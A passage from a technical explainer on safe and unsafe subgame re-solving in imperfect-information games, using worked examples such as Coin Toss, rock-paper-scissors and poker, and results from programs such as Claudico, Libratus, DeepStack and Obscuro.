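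Re-solving can produce an exploitable strategy even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium that reaches every position. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent chooses first and the solver's side then chooses without seeing the choice. In the only equilibrium, both sides play each option a third of the time. If a program keeps the opponent's part of this equilibrium fixed and re-solves its own, every option earns zero on average, so it may settle on always playing Rock, which a real opponent can beat by always playing Paper.

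Unsafe solving does less harm when the opponent still has many ways to punish bad play inside the subgame. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of an opponent who first announces which of many games to play. The program can solve the chosen game in isolation and end up with zero exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the opponent has no moves left in the subgame, so nothing in it penalizes the program for playing predictably.

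### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, introduced a re-solving method with a guarantee. The program solves a gadget game, which consists of the subgame plus some extra choices for the opponent at its start. It builds the version known as the resolving gadget as follows:

1. For each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, it computes the most the opponent could earn from there against the blueprint.
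2. Chance picks a starting position in proportion to the solver's own factor and chance's factor in the reach probability. The opponent's factor is left out.
3. The opponent, who knows its own private information, either takes the amount from step 1 and ends the game, or enters the subgame.
4. The program solves this game and uses the solver's part of the solution.

Leaving out the opponent's factor means that the gadget game is well defined even if the blueprint's opponent never enters the subgame.

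In Coin Toss, the opponent can opt out for 0 with heads or $0.50 with tails, since that is what playing on earns against the blueprint. Always guessing Heads no longer works, because an opponent with tails would enter and win $1. The solver's side must satisfy

1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5,

so it must guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the opt-out amounts are all zero, and only the equal mixture keeps the opponent from earning more than that with one of its three choices.

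This is safe because, in any solution of the gadget game, the opponent gains nothing by entering the subgame, whatever private information it holds. The opponent can always opt out, so it earns at least the opt-out amounts. The solver's side can always follow the blueprint, so the opponent earns no more than that.

The second step carries this back to the full game. An opponent's payoff from the subgame is

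Σ π_opponent(I) × v(I), summing over its information sets I at the start,

where v(I) is its counterfactual value there, which is weighted by chance's and the solver's factors. The opponent can choose the probabilities π_opponent(I) as it likes. But if none of the values v(I) has risen, no choice of probabilities can earn more than the same choice could have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the old one.

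The gadget was originally designed to save memory. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a program for both chess-like and poker-like games, explains that safe re-solving needs only a short summary of the earlier solution: how likely the player is to hold each private hand, and the opponent's counterfactual values. Burch calculates that a program could play limit hold'em from under 16 gigabytes of stored numbers instead of 262 terabytes by discarding the strategy for the later rounds and rebuilding it as needed. Computing the stored numbers this way takes more time, however, because it roughly squares the work.

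### Why the opt-out amounts need a counterfactual best response

The amounts in step 1 have to be correct even for private information with which the opponent would never enter the subgame. Computing them requires a counterfactual best response, which, unlike an ordinary best response, is optimal even at information sets that its own earlier choices rule out.

A small addition to Coin Toss shows what can go wrong. Suppose an opponent who plays on with heads must decide, after the guess, whether to hand over an extra dollar. It should refuse, but the best reply to the blueprint is to sell heads, so the opponent never reaches this decision. A strategy that would hand over the dollar is therefore still an ordinary best response. If the program used that strategy, it would set the opt-out amount for heads at −$1 instead of $0.

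The solver's side can't hold the opponent to both −$1 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The opponent's average payoff in the gadget game is now lowest, at zero, for every h from 3/4 to 1 with no forfeits. These solutions include always guessing Heads, which has an exploitability of $0.75, the same as unsafe solving. Careless values for a decision that the opponent never reaches have therefore removed the safety guarantee.

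The remedy requires no extra computation. Burch and colleagues note that the usual way of computing a best response, which works backwards from the end of the game, already produces a counterfactual best response.

### Max-margin solving

The resolving gadget prevents the strategy from getting worse, but it doesn't require the strategy to improve. The Coin Toss blueprint satisfies both inequalities exactly, so a solver may return it unchanged, including the senseless forfeits. The gadget game also has better solutions, and the solver determines which solution the program gets.

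Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016) proposed a stricter objective, max-margin solving, in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*. It makes the smallest margin across the opponent's information sets as large as possible, where the margin is the amount by which the new strategy lowers what the opponent can earn from an information set. The program uses a gadget game in which it subtracts the opt-out amounts from the payoffs and lets the opponent choose the starting information set. The opponent chooses the one with the smallest margin, so the solver has to improve its strategy there.

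In Coin Toss, the margins are 2h − 1 with heads and 2t − 0.5 with tails. With no forfeits, both margins equal $0.25 at h = 5/8 and t = 3/8. The opponent now earns $0.25 instead of $0.50 by playing on with tails. It still sells heads for $0.50, so its average falls to $0.375.

In the entry game, max-margin solving gives U probability 1/4, because the opponent has only one starting point and the margin there is largest when the solver's guarantee is 1.75.

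It may be impossible to increase the smallest margin, however. If no strategy can reduce what one of the opponent's hands earns, the smallest margin is zero, and doing better against the other hands does not improve the objective. Burch found that max-margin solving made no difference in an experiment on Leduc poker, and gives this as the explanation.

### Reach solving

Max-margin solving still guesses Heads too often. It counts lowering the opponent's earnings from playing on with heads as an improvement, although the opponent would rather sell heads anyway. Brown and Sandholm's reach solving corrects this by taking account of gifts, the amounts an opponent gives up through its mistakes. An opponent who plays on with heads gives up the $0.50 it could have had by selling, so the solver's side can safely give back up to that amount. Reach solving therefore raises the opt-out amount for heads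 from 0 to $0.50. Playing on with tails is not a mistake against this blueprint, so the opt-out amount for tails stays at $0.50.

With equal opt-out amounts, the largest equal margins are at h = t = 1/2. The opponent's average falls to $0.25, which is better than before but still not optimal. If the program instead adds the gift to the resolving gadget, the inequalities allow any h and t of at least 1/4. That range includes the optimal strategy, which the original inequalities ruled out, but it also includes guessing Heads 75% of the time.

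| Method | Guess Heads | Guess Tails | Forfeit | Opponent's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Resolving | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 | the rest | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Reach max-margin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $0.25 |
| Optimal | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

A program can give back each gift only once. Suppose that after the opponent plays on, a public coin flip sends the players to one of two identical guessing subgames, and the blueprint guesses evenly in both. If the program always guessed Tails in one subgame, the opponent would earn $1 there with heads. Play reaches that subgame only half the time, so playing on with heads would earn $0.50 overall, the same as selling. But if the program always guessed Tails in both subgames, playing on with heads would earn $1, and the opponent's best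 average would return to the blueprint's $0.25.

A program that re-solves whichever subgame arises is as exploitable as if it had re-solved them all in advance, even though a single game reaches only one of them. Brown and Sandholm therefore divide the gift between the subgames.

Some gifts may also turn out not to exist. If selling led to further play instead of a fixed price, re-solving that part of the game could reduce the opponent's earnings there from $0.50 to $0.25. The opponent would then give up less by playing on with heads than the blueprint suggests. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm count a gift only when the better alternative would have ended the game immediately, because later re-solving can't change that alternative's value.

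### What the guarantee leaves open

Kubíček and colleagues point out that all these safe methods guarantee only a strategy no worse than the blueprint, so a poor blueprint can still lead to a poor result. If the blueprint responds badly to a mistake, the opponent's opt-out amounts are high, and the new strategy can satisfy them easily. The guarantee is therefore weakest after the mistakes that the blueprint handles worst.

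The proof also assumes an exact solution. For approximate ones, Burch and colleagues bound the possible rise in exploitability, when the program re-solves for both players, by

(n − 1) × ε_S + ε_R,

where ε_S is the exploitability of the original strategy, ε_R is that of the new strategy inside the gadget game, and n is the number of information sets that the two players have at the start of the subgame. After the first three shared cards in hold'em, each player can hold 1,176 different hands, so n is 2,352 and the bound is very loose.

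In practice the errors seem to be small. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) built the resolving gadget into a neural network's training and re-solved every decision in Leduc poker, Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. Re-solving substantially improved weak blueprints, but it seemed to make the strongest ones in Leduc and Goofspiel slightly more exploitable, probably because the solver had too little time to converge and its estimates were noisy.

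### What happened in poker

Burch tested safe and unsafe re-solving on a Leduc blueprint from an abstraction that hides some of the shared cards. A player with a jack, for example, can't tell whether the shared card is a queen or a king. The blueprint's exploitability was 0.382 chips per game. With the resolving gadget, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.29 and kept fluctuating, because nothing in the gadget determines which of its solutions is chosen. With unsafe re-solving, it was 0.39.

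The results of direct play were less one-sided. Against the original blueprint, unsafe solving won 0.032 chips per game and safe re-solving won 0.028. The blueprint is the ideal opponent for unsafe solving, because unsafe solving's assumption about the opponent's earlier play is then true. Against an opponent who had prepared the best reply to the blueprint, safe re-solving did better than unsafe solving by about 0.2 chips per game, about fifty times unsafe solving's advantage against the blueprint.

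Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in much larger games. Flop hold'em and turn hold'em are no-limit games that stop after two and three betting rounds, with only a few bet sizes. Each blueprint came from an abstraction that grouped hands. In flop hold'em, this reduced the 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence to 200, 2,000 or 30,000. The program then re-solved the game without grouping as soon as the players saw the new shared cards. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

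| Method | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 2,000 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach max-margin, larger gifts | 130.3 | 66.8 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
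| Estimated opt-out amounts | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Best combination | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

With 200 groups, unsafe solving reduced exploitability by more than three quarters and did about twice as well as max-margin solving. With 30,000 groups, it turned a fairly good blueprint into a strategy worse than the crudest blueprint in the table. The method has no built-in check that would predict this. In a smaller version of the flop game, also with 30,000 groups, unsafe solving had the lowest exploitability of all the methods, at 0.55.

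Kubíček and colleagues found a similar pattern in Goofspiel, Leduc and liar's dice, where unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints and worse as the blueprints improved. This is probably because a player close to equilibrium is nearly indifferent between several actions, so tiny errors in the blueprint's probabilities decide which one looks best. If the blueprint has the opponent playing Paper 34% of the time and Rock and Scissors 33% each, unsafe solving always replies with Scissors. This gains almost nothing against that opponent, and a player who always chooses Rock would beat it every game.

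One way to contain this is to penalise the new strategy for moving away from the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if a program solves a game with such a penalty, the total distance between its solution and the original strategies is at most

ε/η,

where ε is the exploitability of the original strategies and η is the strength of the penalty. The better the blueprint, the less the program can change it. In their tests on rock-paper-scissors, a fixed penalty kept unsafe solving close to equilibrium. When they let the reference strategy move along with the solution, the program drifted towards an exploitable reply. The limit applies to the game the program actually solves, though, so re-solving many subgames separately can still raise exploitability in the full game by more.

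Gifts helped only slightly in the strictly safe version of Brown and Sandholm's experiment. In flop hold'em, the program has to share each gift among 1,755 possible sets of three cards, many of which don't need it. Giving every subgame 1,755 times its safe share worked better but weakened the safety guarantee. In one game, multiplying the safe share by about 1,000 worked best, and multiplying it by 100,000 worked worse than ignoring gifts.

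### Giving up strict safety for better values

The biggest gains came from changing the opt-out amounts. The safe amounts are what the opponent could earn against the blueprint, which is a lot if the blueprint is poor. Brown and Sandholm replace them with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players played well.

This works because an abstraction can estimate values well even when its strategies are bad. In an abstraction of flop hold'em 0.02% the size of the full game, the first player's strategy loses 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent. An equilibrium strategy loses 37, and the abstraction's estimate of that loss is 35. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, max-margin solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is within 2Δ of the lowest achievable by changing play only inside the subgames, at least in games where all actions are public. If the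 estimates are bad, the result can be worse than the blueprint.

Burch tried much the same idea in Leduc, taking the opt-out amounts from the blueprint's play against itself. Exploitability fell to 0.143 chips per game, compared with 0.288 for the safe amounts. Burch also proved that setting the amounts too low raises exploitability by at most the total shortfall.

Exact limits make less sense when the opt-out amounts are estimates. Suppose the opponent holds one of two hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy would hold the opponent to 0.99 with the first hand and 9.99 with the second, and another to 1.01 and 0. Resolving and max-margin solving both choose the first strategy, because the second exceeds one of the limits by 0.01. A player who knew the estimates were rough would surely prefer the second. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat each opt-out amount as a random draw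 around its estimate, so that slightly exceeding the limit for one hand no longer outweighs a large reduction for the other.

The best combination in the table uses estimates, random variation and enlarged gifts. It beat unsafe solving in seven of the nine tests across the three games, and unlike unsafe solving it never did worse than the blueprint. But it lacks the resolving gadget's formal guarantee.

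### Solving without common knowledge

In hold'em, a program can list every pair of private hands in a subgame, because there are at most about 1.6 million. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) covers games where such a list would be too long to build. In dark chess, also known as Fog of War chess, a single information set can contain 10 million positions. In each of these, the opponent may consider many other positions possible, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ or more. The opponent must also consider which positions the solver's side would think possible in each of those.

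Zhang and Sandholm's method keeps only the positions the solver's side still considers possible and holds its strategy fixed everywhere else. This makes the subgame much smaller but removes the safety guarantee, even with a gadget game. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to the solver's side. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins if they match. The blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time for every number, which is slightly too often.

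If the number is 7, the program calculates its correction as if it will still choose heads 52% of the time for the other 99 numbers. The best correction is then to always choose tails with a 7, because this lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48%, which is closer to half. The same calculation applies to every other number, so the program always chooses tails, and an opponent who also always chooses tails wins every game.

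Re-solving is safe if the program saves each new solution in its blueprint and uses it only in later games, so that each correction takes the previous ones into account. It is also safe if the program re-solves only at information sets whose corrections can't accumulate. Without either precaution, a program that starts from an exact equilibrium is still safe against every equilibrium strategy of the opponent, but other strategies may beat it.

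Zhang and Sandholm ran the method without these precautions on blueprints with built-in, systematic errors, which should be its worst case. Exploitability rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098 in the number game but fell in the nine other tests, which included versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc, Goofspiel and liar's dice. Their dark chess program lost 9–1 to the game's top-rated human player. Obscuro, the stronger program that followed, solves both the resolving and max-margin gadgets and uses a heuristic to choose between the two answers, according to Kubíček and colleagues.

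## What happens when the opponent makes a move that the solved model leaves out?

A no-limit poker program usually solves a model with only a few bet sizes, so an opponent can bet an amount that the program has no stored reply to. In the earlier examples of bad play, the strategy had an entry for the information set, even if it was a poor one. When the model leaves out a bet, it also leaves out every information set that follows, so the program needs another way to choose a reply.

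The small no-limit game from an earlier section shows both cases. The pot holds $1, and the opponent, who knows whether its hand wins, can check, bet $1 or bet $2. An equilibrium opponent never bets $1, but solving a model that includes this bet still gives a probability of calling it, between 1/2 and 2/3. If the programmer leaves the $1 bet out to save space, the solution gives only the probability of calling the $2 bet, which is 1/3. The $1 bet is then an off-tree action, a legal move that the solved game tree doesn't contain.

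### Action translation

For years, the usual answer was action translation, which treats an unlisted bet as a listed one of similar size. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the formula that one strong program used. If the opponent bets x times the pot, and the nearest listed sizes are A and B times the pot, the program treats the bet as A with probability

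f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. In the small game, x is 1 and the nearest listed sizes are a check (A = 0) and the $2 bet (B = 2), so f(x) is 1/4. A quarter of the time, the solver's side treats the $1 bet as a bet of nothing, which it always calls. Otherwise, it treats the bet as $2 and calls one time in three. Overall it calls with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is within the equilibrium range. The formula comes from exact solutions of simplified poker games, so it is no surprise that it works here.

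Translating a bet causes trouble later in the hand, because the program looks up its next moves in the part of the model that follows the listed bet, where the pot is a different size. Suppose the model contains bets of half the pot and the full pot, the pot starts at 200 chips, and the opponent bets three quarters of the pot in each of three rounds. If the program calls every time, the real pot grows by a factor of 2.5 per round. The pot in the model doubles or triples each round, depending on which listed bet the program chose.

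| After round | Real pot | Model's pot, if each bet becomes half the pot | Model's pot, if each bet becomes the full pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 800 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 3,125 | 1,600 | 5,400 |

The formula picks half the pot with probability 3/7. The pot size the program uses is therefore about half the real one in 8% of these hands, and over 70% too large in another 19%. Even a perfect strategy for a pot of 1,600 chips can be a bad one for a pot of 3,125, because pot size affects which hands are worth a call.

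### The Claudico match

Claudico, which Ganzfried built with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used this formula against four leading professionals in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Each professional played 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against it. Together they won 732,713 chips, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand. The result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

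In one of two hands that Ganzfried describes as spoiled by translation, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before any shared cards appeared, after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to call, and it had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines. Translation had mapped the opponent's raise to a smaller one, so Claudico was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. If the call was for all the remaining chips, Claudico had to put in 10,000 more for a final pot of 40,000, which gives the 25%. In the model, it had to put in 13,000 more and needed 32.5%, so an easy call looked like a close decision.

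In the other hand, Claudico put in about three quarters of its chips and then folded to an all-in bet, although it had the top pair and a good chance of a flush. The opponent had earlier raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the model. The formula treated this raise as a call, which it had about a 3% chance of doing. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, later went through the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size in the model.

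Claudico's mistake in a third hand had a different cause. It bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with three spades on the table and none in its hand. Holding a spade would have made it less likely that the opponent had a strong flush, but the model grouped weak hands together whether or not they contained a spade.

Ganzfried calls the mismatch between the real pot and the model's pot the "off-tree problem" and reports that Polk seemed to consider it Claudico's biggest weakness. Each mistake was unlikely on any one hand, but a person who notices the pattern can keep betting the amounts that cause the mistakes. The match doesn't show how much of Claudico's loss came from this problem.

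None of the fixes available at the time was satisfactory. Adding more bet sizes narrows the gaps, but the model soon becomes too large to solve. Some programs from the University of Alberta would deliberately make a bad bet to bring the real pot back in line with the model's and avoid another mistake. Claudico re-solved the last betting round with the correct pot size, and Polk thought the program played best there. But re-solving didn't help in the first three rounds, where both bad folds happened.

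### How much could a worst-case opponent win?

Lisý and Bowling tested several programs with Local Best Response, their method for finding a lower bound on exploitability. It has access to the program's strategy, so it can use Bayes' rule to track how likely the program is to hold each hand. At each turn, it picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

The next table shows its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the last two columns, it only checked or called during the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

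| Program | Folds and calls only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margins in matches among the top three were less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against a worst-case opponent, both would have lost far more than if they had folded every hand.

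Most of the first four programs' losses didn't require an off-tree bet. Their models almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so the losses in the middle column come mainly from grouping different hands together. Lisý and Bowling therefore blame card grouping more than missing bet sizes.

The Full Cards program isolates the effect of missing bets because it groups no hands, while its model contains only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. An exact worst-case opponent limited to those moves wins 90 thousandths per hand, and Local Best Response, a cruder opponent, loses under the same limit. When Local Best Response can use other bet sizes, it wins 2,403. Translating bets at random instead of always to the nearest size reduced this to 1,981, with a margin of error of 224. The program played with half the usual number of chips, so it can only be roughly compared with the other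 four programs, but missing bets alone were enough to make its strategy worse than folding every hand.

### Solving the unlisted move during play

A program can avoid translation by building and solving a subgame that starts right after the unlisted bet, with the real pot. In Brown and Sandholm's nested re-solving, the program then adds the solution to its blueprint. If the opponent later makes another unlisted bet, the program repeats the process inside the new branch.

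The program normally calculates the opponent's opt-out amounts from the blueprint's play in the subgame, but the blueprint has no play to use after a bet outside the model. Brown and Sandholm instead set the opt-out amount for each hand to what the opponent could have earned with it by choosing the best move in the model. This is meant to keep the opponent from gaining anything by choosing the outside bet over the bets in the model.

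In the small game with only a check and a $2 bet in the model, the opponent earns 7/6 with a winning hand and −1/2 with a losing one. If the solver's side calls the unlisted $1 bet with probability c, it must satisfy

1/2 + c ≤ 7/6 and 1/2 − 2c ≤ −1/2,

so c must be between 1/2 and 2/3. This is exactly the equilibrium range for the full game, even though the blueprint never included the $1 bet. Max-margin solving chooses 5/9, which makes the gaps in the two inequalities equal.

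Brown and Sandholm call this the inexpensive method. It can't be combined with unsafe solving, because Bayes' rule requires the probability that the opponent makes the bet with each hand, and the blueprint doesn't include those probabilities. Their expensive method starts one step earlier, at the opponent's decision, where it adds the new bet to the options and re-solves everything that could follow any of them. If the unlisted bet is the first move of the game, this means solving the whole game again.

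They compared these methods with translation in a version of flop hold'em, the two-round no-limit game from their other experiments. The program's model allowed bets of half the pot and the full pot, while the opponent could also bet three quarters of the pot. There was no card grouping, so the missing bet was the main difference between the two models. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

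| Response to the unlisted bet | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Action translation | 1,465 |
| Resolving gadget, inexpensive | 150.2 |
| Reach max-margin, expensive | 149.2 |
| Unsafe, expensive | 148.3 |
| Max-margin, inexpensive | 122.0 |
| Reach max-margin, inexpensive | 119.1 |

Every form of re-solving cut exploitability by about 90% or more. The method that used more computation did no better than the one that used less, and it did slightly worse with reach max-margin solving. The test covered only one missing bet size, midway between two sizes in the model, so it doesn't show how well re-solving works when the model lacks an important bet altogether.

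### What estimated opt-out amounts give up

The inexpensive method isn't strictly safe, because its opt-out amounts are estimates. They are accurate if the model contains at least one nearly optimal move for each of the opponent's hands. Brown and Sandholm found that a few well-chosen moves were generally enough.

Suppose the programmer had left out the $2 bet instead of the $1 bet. With a winning hand, the opponent's best listed moves then earn only 1, although the $2 bet would earn 7/6 against good play. If the opponent does bet $2, no calling probability can hold it to both opt-out amounts, because the probability would have to be at most 1/4 for the winning hand and at least 1/3 for the losing hand. The methods handle this conflict differently.

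| Response to the unlisted $2 bet | Probability of calling | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Translation to $1 | 1/2 | $0.167 |
| Max-margin | 3/10 | $0.017 |
| Resolving gadget | 1/3 | $0 |

Max-margin solving spreads the shortfall evenly over the two hands, which makes the strategy slightly exploitable. The resolving gadget happens to find the right answer. Both do much better than translation, but neither is guaranteed to.

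Max-margin solving still has its bound of twice the largest estimation error. Here that error is 1/6, so the bound is $0.33, about twenty times the actual exploitability. In a large game nobody knows the largest error, so nobody can use the bound to certify a particular strategy.

To make the method strictly safe, the program could use translation to define a reply, then set the opt-out amounts to the most the opponent could earn against that reply. Brown and Sandholm rejected this because it could take a lot of computation and would probably perform poorly. It would guarantee only that the program does no worse than it would with translation, which is a very low standard.

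Kubicek and colleagues point out that when a program re-solves repeatedly, the values and probabilities in each new subgame must also match the strategy it actually played in the previous one. If the program takes these numbers from the original blueprint instead, even a safe gadget loses its guarantee.

### Libratus and DeepStack

Libratus used nested re-solving to beat four top professionals in January 2017, by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. It relied on a detailed blueprint for the first two betting rounds, then re-solved when play reached the third and again after every later bet by the opponent. The professionals could still find bet sizes in the early rounds that the blueprint lacked. Libratus used their bets to prioritize which missing sizes to add, computed replies to them overnight, and used those replies in later play.

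DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) uses continual re-solving. It solves a new subgame every time it has to act and then discards the solution, so it never has a strategy for the whole game. Between decisions, it keeps only the two lists that safe re-solving needs, one of the probabilities of its own possible hands and one of upper limits on the opponent's values.

After its own action, DeepStack updates both lists from the subgame it has just solved. When new shared cards appear, it removes the hands they rule out and takes the opponent's new values from the same solution. After an opponent's bet, it changes neither list, because the limits already allow for the opponent's best choice and so hold for any bet size. DeepStack then solves a subgame with the real pot, so it doesn't need to translate the bet. Brown and Sandholm note that this is similar to their inexpensive method.

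Solving to the end of the hand at every decision would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that. Moravčík and colleagues prove that, with T iterations of CFR per decision, exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the estimated values, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. This theorem assumes that the program considers every legal action. To act within a few seconds, DeepStack includes only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, so the guarantee no longer applies. Future bets can still be missing from its calculations, but once the opponent makes one, DeepStack starts again from the actual situation.

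DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Local Best Response lost to it in every setting Moravčík and colleagues tried. With 56 bet sizes, Local Best Response won 2,403 thousandths per hand from Full Cards but lost 775 to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack had fixed the most obvious weakness to unlisted bets, but it doesn't prove low exploitability, because Local Best Response also lost to Full Cards in the setting where an exact counter-strategy would have won.

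### Programs that search as they play

More recent programs rely even more heavily on search during play. Kubíček and colleagues say search made the central difference in achieving superhuman play in poker and Fog of War chess. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, doesn't start from a precomputed blueprint strategy, so an opponent can't make a move that the blueprint leaves out.

Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million. On each turn, it picks a few hundred of these at random, adds them to the tree left over from its previous turn, and solves the result while expanding it. An opponent's move that was missing from the old tree can therefore enter the new tree through the sampled positions. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* acknowledges that the method isn't always sound, because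 it discards positions that could matter if players reason far enough about each other's knowledge.

As Obscuro expands the tree, one player tries every move with some probability while the other follows its current strategy, and the two regularly swap roles. Obscuro therefore still examines the opponent's mistakes, but it spends little or no search on positions that arise only when both players depart from their current strategies. The paper argues that such positions are irrelevant to equilibrium play. In a 10,000-game match, this version scored 53.3% against one that let both players explore. Running on consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill and beat the top-ranked human 16–4.

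Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, combines search with a neural network that can propose a move in any position. An unexpected move by the opponent therefore can't leave it without a reply, though the reply may be poor if the position is unfamiliar. According to Kubicek and colleagues, the search makes a single small improvement to the network's strategy, which limits both the possible harm and the possible gain.

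Their own method continues training the network during play, and it won over 80% of Battleship games against an opponent that didn't do so. It uses the network's estimates of what the opponent would earn if both players followed the blueprint as the opt-out amounts.

With three or more players, re-solving has no general guarantee even when the opt-out amounts are exact, because a change of strategy can move winnings from one opponent to another. Pluribus, the six-player poker program, re-solved without such a guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, propose checking each new strategy before using it. The program computes each opponent's best reply inside the subgame and uses it to bound how much the new strategy could increase the most that any player can gain by switching strategies. If the bound is too high, the program keeps its blueprint.

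Without this check, re-solving raised that gain beyond a small tolerance in 80% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 12% in three-player Leduc. The check rejected every harmful update, but also some harmless ones. It accepted 86% of the updates from a standard gadget in Leduc but only 41% in Kuhn poker. With six players, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the re-solving.

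## Why does the same fault return inside safe re-solving?

A gadget game usually has many equilibria, and a program that accepts any of them can end up with bad play in situations that are never reached under the equilibrium it finds. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm showed in January 2026 that this happens inside safe re-solving, and that it is more harmful there than in an ordinary zero-sum game. In the real game, a sensible opponent may reach a situation that goes unreached in the gadget game, so bad play there can leave the strategy exploitable.

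The same fault returns because the resolving gadget lets the opponent opt out of the subgame and take the amount it could have earned against the blueprint. If the blueprint plays the subgame badly, that amount is large, and the opponent opts out against any strategy that is no worse than the blueprint. All such strategies therefore give the solver the same payoff in the gadget, however well they would play if the opponent entered. The real game has no opt-out, so the opponent plays on against whichever strategy the solver returned.

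### Matching Pennies with a forfeit

In one of the paper's examples, the opponent secretly picks heads or tails. The solver's side then either guesses, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Guessing heads half the time and tails half the time guarantees 0.5 on average, the value of the game.

The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. It averages 0 against an opponent who picked heads and −0.5 against one who picked tails, so its exploitability is 1. Those two averages are also what the solver's side receives in the gadget if the opponent opts out. Let f, h and t be the probabilities of forfeiting, guessing heads and guessing tails. The opponent gains nothing by entering as long as

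h − f ≥ 0 and t − f ≥ −0.5.

The blueprint satisfies both conditions exactly, so it is a solution of the resolving gadget. The optimal strategy is also a solution, with the same value in the gadget.

Max-margin solving makes the smallest improvement over the blueprint as large as possible. Here that means maximising the smaller of h − f and t − f + 0.5, and the only solution is f = 0, h = 0.75 and t = 0.25.

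| Strategy | Forfeit | Heads | Tails | Guaranteed payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (solves the resolving gadget) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Max-margin | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal (also solves the resolving gadget) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Three hidden states

Max-margin solving can also leave play undetermined. In another of the paper's games, chance picks one of three states with equal probability. The solver's side recognises state 1 but can't tell states 2 and 3 apart, while the opponent recognises state 3 but can't tell states 1 and 2 apart. Each side then chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In states 2 and 3, the solver's side wins 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. In state 1, it wins the following:

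| Solver's side | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 2 |

The optimal strategy plays heads two thirds of the time in state 1 and half the time otherwise, which guarantees 7/9. The blueprint differs only in state 1, where it always plays tails. This lowers its guarantee to 1/3, so its exploitability is 4/9.

Suppose the solver's side plays heads with probability x in state 1 and keeps the even mixture elsewhere. Against an opponent who is in state 1 or 2, it averages

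(2x + 0.5)/2 if the opponent plays heads, and (2.5 − x)/2 if the opponent plays tails.

The blueprint's guarantee there is 0.25, and both amounts are at least 0.25 for every x. The opponent in the resolving gadget therefore has no reason to enter, and every x is a solution. Every x is also a solution in the max-margin gadget, because the opponent enters through state 3, where the blueprint is already perfect and the margin can't exceed zero. Both methods can return the optimal strategy, but they can also return the blueprint unchanged.

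### Trembles at the entrance

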